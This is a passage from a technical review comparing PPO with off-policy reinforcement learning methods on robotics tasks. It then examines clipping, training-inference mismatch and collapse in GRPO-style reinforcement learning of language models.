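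PPO learned to hover a few centimetres from the targets and collect about 2.5 points per step. Its episodes earned 1,424 points on average, compared with 347 for SAC, so the total reward made PPO look far better. With discounting, though, finishing at once was the better choice. It earns a bonus of 300, while hovering forever is worth about 2.5 / 0.01 = 250 at PPO's γ of 0.99 and only 83 at γ = 0.97. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu retrained PPO with γ = 0.97, and it still succeeded only 4% of the time.

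More data didn't help either. One run reached a success rate of only about 15% to 22% by 16 million steps, and another reached 1% after 50 million. With a reward function that gave nothing for hovering, PPO's success rate fell from 10% to 0 and SAC's from 84% to 54%.

They argue that PPO fails because it rarely finishes the task by chance and discards each success after a few epochs, while SAC replays it many times. This is plausible, but they tried each change with only one seed, and none of the changes directly tests the effect of replay. SAC also explores differently and used its own settings, which they chose by hand without searching equally for both methods. The failure resembles the 100-action problem of Hsu and colleagues, in which PPO got stuck on mediocre actions. Clipping can't fix either problem, because the policy seldom samples the better behaviour.

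#### The fighter aircraft

In a simulation by Dantas and colleagues, published in November 2026, two aircraft fight two others that follow fixed rules. PPO earned the most reward, whether it controlled one aircraft or both. SAC learned steadily but reached a lower reward. TD3 improved early and then got worse, which Dantas and colleagues attribute to lucky random choices at the start.

Dantas and colleagues used the default settings of a popular software library, except for the batch size and how often each method trains. The study therefore tests which method works untuned, but the defaults may have put SAC at a disadvantage. Each of the 16 copies took 128 steps between training phases. With the library's default of one gradient step per phase, SAC would have made only a few hundred gradient steps in the whole run, compared with tens of thousands for PPO. PPO's advantage may therefore come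 more from the settings than from the type of data. PPO also took the longest to train one aircraft, about 6.8 hours, compared with 5.7 for SAC and 4.7 for TD3.

### Fresh data with a Q-function

Some recent methods, such as REPPO (*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, 2025), learn from the current policy's data, as PPO does, but train the policy through a Q-function. In REPPO, the Q-function learns from targets that contain many real rewards. REPPO computes these targets once per batch, so it needs no target network. It is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning because its targets contain no maximum over actions.

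REPPO then updates its policy along the gradient of the Q-function, much as SAC does. To keep the policy from choosing actions the critic wasn't trained on, REPPO adds a KL trust region, as *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. While the new policy stays within the KL limit, each sample trains it towards higher Q-values and more randomness. Beyond the limit, the sample only moves it back towards the old policy, whereas PPO's clip doesn't move the policy back.

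Gao and colleagues' method, AA-PDA, also uses only fresh data. It trains a network to predict a running average of advantages over all past batches. By the hundredth batch, the latest batch has a weight of 2% in that average, so the network's predictions reflect earlier batches even though the method doesn't store them. A second network then learns actions with high predicted advantages, with a penalty for straying from the initial policy but no clip.

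AA-PDA beat PPO on most of the 12 tasks with similar training time. Averaged over the middle half of the normalised results, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.80 for TD3 and 0.90 for SAC. SAC took 13 to 48 times as long to train. These results and those of PQN, the Q-learning method without a replay buffer, suggest that a learned function of states and actions can work well without replay. In Gao and colleagues' tests, though, SAC learned more from the same number of steps.

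### How the answer depends on conditions

#### The cost of data

PPO is a poor choice when environment steps are hard to collect. On 40 tasks with a single copy of the environment, Kim and colleagues found that PPO did particularly badly compared with FlashSAC and several other data-efficient methods. Sabatini and colleagues want SAC to work in simulation partly so that the same algorithm can keep learning on a real robot, where PPO would need far too much data.

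PPO can be faster than off-policy methods when data are quick to collect, even though it uses more data. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, trained with 2,048 parallel copies of the environment, with SAC and TD-MPC2, trained with one copy each, on 18 control tasks with six seeds. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps, but PPO often reached a good score in less time. This result applies to the usual set-ups, not to SAC with thousands of copies. Varying the robots' mass, friction and other properties during training did not consistently benefit any method more than the others.

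#### The number of environments

With thousands of copies and a fairly simple robot, PPO is a safe default, and adapting SAC barely improves final return. On complex robots, the adapted off-policy methods have the advantage. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a real humanoid, PPO needed about 3 hours of training for flat ground and nearly 20 for stairs, compared with 20 minutes and 4 hours for FlashSAC. But Sabatini and colleagues found that their SAC took longer to train than PPO, partly because it made ten times as many gradient steps per round, and they consider this gap hard to remove. The speed of an off-policy method therefore depends heavily on its design.

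PPO and off-policy methods sometimes perform similarly in parallel simulation. *CRAX* (2026) compares PPO and SAC on four simulated tasks with safety limits, controlling how often SAC replays each transition, and finds similar rewards. Without a safety term in its objective, SAC exceeded the limit on all four tasks, while PPO stayed within it on one.

#### The length of training

Both PPO and off-policy methods can fail in long runs. PPO can collapse when its network features deteriorate, and FastSAC can lose its early gains. Short tests can also make PPO look better or worse than it is. The air-combat study trained for only 500,000 steps, which is few for any of these methods. But PPO can stay stuck even with long training, as it did over 50 million steps in the robot-arm study.

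#### Effort spent on tuning

For someone who will run only the default settings, it matters most where those defaults came from. SAC's common settings come from research on standard control tasks with one environment, and SAC did best on such tasks in Gao and colleagues' comparison. PPO's robot settings come from work with thousands of parallel copies of the environment, where PPO long did best. On a task unlike either of these, the defaults are risky for both methods, and the dual-arm and air-combat studies show that either one can lose. Tuning narrows the gap in stability, because most known causes of SAC's failures on robots now have simple remedies.

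## Do the gains carry over to language models?

The gains carry over only partly. Many developers now train language models with methods that keep PPO's clip. The best known of these, GRPO, has no critic and so no value estimates that could diverge. Training can still collapse, often because the policy that wrote the text differs slightly from the policy in training. The clip helps when the difference comes from the policy updates, but it does much less when the difference comes from the software.

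### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each token in its vocabulary. For a maths problem, the reward is typically 1 at the end if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, without discounting. An answer can be 20,000 tokens long, so the model may take 20,000 actions for a single reward.

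Training starts from a capable model that already solves some of the problems, so the rewards are informative from the start. But a bad update can destroy abilities that took far more computation to build. Learning rates are therefore low, commonly 0.000001, which is 300 times lower than in PPO's 2017 robot experiments.

### Training without a critic

As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, point out, a critic for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself and hard to make reliable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares answers with each other instead. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the advantage of each answer is:

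A = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58, including those in any correct steps. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to each token. Since it learns no value function, it doesn't bootstrap, so the deadly triad can't arise.

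A critic can also be trained without bootstrapping. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, trains the critic only on the final results of finished answers. The policy's advantages still depend on the critic. With the paper's λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 steps before the end. An error in the critic can therefore distort the policy's updates, but it can't affect the critic's targets.

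The method updates the policy after every 8,000 tokens of an answer, which can be up to 24,000 tokens long. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained this way, solved 62% of the problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. The method took 60% less time than ordinary PPO to reach a similar score.

### Where the gap comes from

As in PPO, several updates on each batch move the model being trained away from the model that generated the answers. Zheng and colleagues, for example, make four updates per batch.

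Large systems also generate text while training continues, to keep their hardware busy. A long coding task can take hours or days, so different versions of the model may write different parts of the same answer.

Finally, the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can compute different probabilities from identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Models normally use more precise formats, with much smaller errors.

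Small errors can have large effects in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some parts of the network, called experts, for each token. A rounding difference can change which experts the model activates, and ordinary updates change them too. Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the activated experts in a 48-layer Qwen model changed after each update, even for the same text.

### Small changes in a long answer

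Suppose training raises the probability of every token in a correct answer by 0.1%. Each token's probability ratio is then 1.001, far inside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its ratio is 1.001 raised to the power of the number of tokens. GRPO's surrogate, however, only adds up the per-token changes.

| Length of answer | Ratio implied by adding the changes | Actual ratio |
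|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.1 | 1.105 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 tokens | 11 | about 22,000 |

Random errors compound more slowly than errors that all go in the same direction. If each token's ratio is off by 1%, up or down at random, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer is typically off by a factor of about 2.7.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* bounds the surrogate's error for answers of up to T tokens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most 2T(T − 1)D², where D is the largest share of choices on which the two policies must differ in any state. For 1,000 tokens, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible reward, once D passes 0.07%. Like TRPO's bound, it gives no guarantee at practical step sizes.

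Zheng and colleagues' Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives each answer a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. They use a clip range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. In the example, GSPO would stop rewarding the increase well before the ratios reached 1.001. For a 1,000-token answer, GSPO's range corresponds to a total ratio between 0.74 and 1.49.

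"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. GSPO trained stably and learned faster. GRPO needed an extra technique that reuses the experts from the old policy when computing the ratios. The paper also reports that GRPO's collapses often could not be reversed by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clip range.

Zheng and colleagues attribute GSPO's stability to its more accurate weighting of each answer's gradient. However, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing the weights but keeping the clip left GSPO's learning curves nearly unchanged on a Qwen3-30B-A3B model. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from discarding answers whose probability has already moved far enough. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that using one ratio per answer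 has a drawback, because it hides differences between tokens.

### Collapse from software differences alone

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest test of numerical mismatch. It compares vLLM, a standard text generator, with VeXact, a generator whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. The table shows the average reward during training on maths problems.

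| Model and method | Standard generator | VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Reaches 0.57, then falls to 0.26 | Reaches 0.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, old probabilities from the training program | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovers, then drops to nearly 0 | Stays around 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, old probabilities from the generator | Falls to about 0.4 | Stays around 0.93 |

VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds. This is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can cause collapse, and that GRPO's clip doesn't prevent it.

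Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why by splitting the gap into two ratios:

- The update ratio is the training program's probability with the new weights divided by its probability with the old weights.
- The mismatch ratio is the training program's probability with the old weights divided by the generator's probability with the same weights.

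If the training program supplies the old probabilities, the clip acts only on the update ratio. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses that began with a few mismatched tokens, or even one. The generator could give one of these tokens a probability above 0.4, while the training program gave it about 0.01. The mismatch ratio is then at most about 0.025, but the update ratio starts at 1, so the token keeps its full gradient.

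When the clipped ratio uses the generator's probabilities, it includes the mismatch, but the gradient still improves the training program's version of the model. In a test of this setup on simpler maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities rose despite a negative advantage or fell despite a positive one, compared with none under VeXact.

KL divergence, the usual warning sign, can also fail to reveal a problem. When the training program supplied the old probabilities, the measured KL divergence looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. A rule that stops updates at a KL threshold, which helped PPO on simulated robots, would have missed this failure.

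### Why the errors build up

Marek and Ryabinin attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. Suppose the training program gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, but the generator picks A 51% of the time. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average gradient on A's log-odds is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01, so training still makes A more likely. The generator then receives the new weights and adds its error again, so A's probability keeps rising. If the generator stayed at 51%, A's probability in the training program would stop rising when it reached 51%. The target moves with the estimate, as in the two-state example of diverging values, although no value function is involved here.

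Subtracting the group's average reward weakens this drift but doesn't remove it. A promising beginning still has a positive average advantage, which pulls the model towards the generator's errors. An exact value function would cancel the drift by subtracting the expected reward at each point in the text. Dropping the critic therefore avoids the deadly triad but also gives up a possible protection against drift.

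In tests on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO's clip kept training stable when the generator received new weights only every 64 steps, but training collapsed when the generator used heavily rounded numbers or had random noise in its weights. This fits the clip's design, which is meant to handle changes in the policy. Subtracting the average drift directly, which Marek and Ryabinin call score centering, kept training stable under rounding and noise.

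On Qwen3-30B-A3B, training without any correction was stable for 800 steps when the generator used 8-bit numbers, but collapsed within 200 steps when the generator stored part of its working memory in 4-bit numbers. Marek and Ryabinin exaggerated the mismatch and used short answers to get results quickly. Milder mismatch may take longer to cause a collapse, which would explain why other groups disagree about how unstable this training is.

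Most other corrections multiply a token's gradient by its mismatch ratio, with a cap. Yu and colleagues estimate that without the cap, a few extreme tokens could make the gradient more than 20 times as noisy as with no correction. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratios and discarding answers with a large total mismatch nearly matched VeXact's results.

### Is the clip active at all?

As in other uses of PPO, the clip has no effect on the first update of each batch, provided that the program computes the old and new probabilities in the same way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a developer can therefore turn clipping on without it ever having an effect, which happens if each batch gets only one update. With four updates per batch, the clip has no effect on at least a quarter of them.

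Later updates often clip few tokens as well. Zheng and colleagues found that GRPO clipped about a hundredth as many tokens as GSPO, and changing the clip ranges didn't close the gap. The policy probably stays close to the old one largely because the learning rate is low, as was the case for PPO without a clip on simulated robots. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that mismatch is not constant and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training to remedy it.

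### The clip range and exploration

A fixed clip range can also narrow what the model tries. In *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a limit of 1.2 allows a token with probability 0.8 to gain 0.16 per batch, but a token with probability 0.01 to gain only 0.002. Common tokens can therefore crowd out rare but useful ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports part of this argument, finding that the upper limit makes the model's choices less varied and the lower limit makes them more varied.

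Cai and colleagues' method, RIPO, makes the range wider for rare tokens:

clip range = 1 ± √(δ / old probability)

With δ = 0.02, the token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.024, while the token with probability 0.8 can reach only about 0.93. After 300 steps of training on maths problems, Qwen3-8B solved an average of 38.5% of the problems from seven competitions with RIPO, compared with 32.1% with GSPO, 30.6% with DAPO (a version of GRPO with an upper limit of 1.28) and 28.5% with GRPO. With GRPO, the variety of the model's choices fell almost to zero during training.

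RIPO also had the best average on three other models. These averages come from repeated tests of the trained models, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Widening only the upper side of RIPO's range made the model's choices too random, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 43.8% to below 30%.

The ratio is also a poor measure of change for high-probability tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, still inside the clip range, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. The paper proposes DPPO, which limits the change in the distribution instead and did better than GRPO on AIME 2024. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests with noisy weights, however, DPPO collapsed after 160, 80 and 20 steps as the noise increased.

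### Training on stored answers

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested how long GRPO can train on the same stored batch. They made 1,024 updates before generating new answers, instead of the usual four or so. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the clip removed more and more of the gradient and learning levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

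They traced the collapse to wrong answers containing a token that training had made at least 10,000 times less likely. The model would now almost never write the text through that token, but later tokens can still have ratios near 1, so the clip doesn't remove their gradients. Removing only the unlikely tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did.

Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clip range and discards any wrong answer that contains such a token. The table shows average scores on five maths tests after 4,096 updates.

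| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

μ-GRPO was about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary GRPO on average. Tian and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen on the same tests, so the scores could hide a decline late in training. Generating all the answers once at the start also lowered the Qwen2.5-Math-7B score to 45.7, so some fresh data still helped.

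Since GRPO has no value function, these experiments don't show whether a Q-function trained on stored text would be stable.
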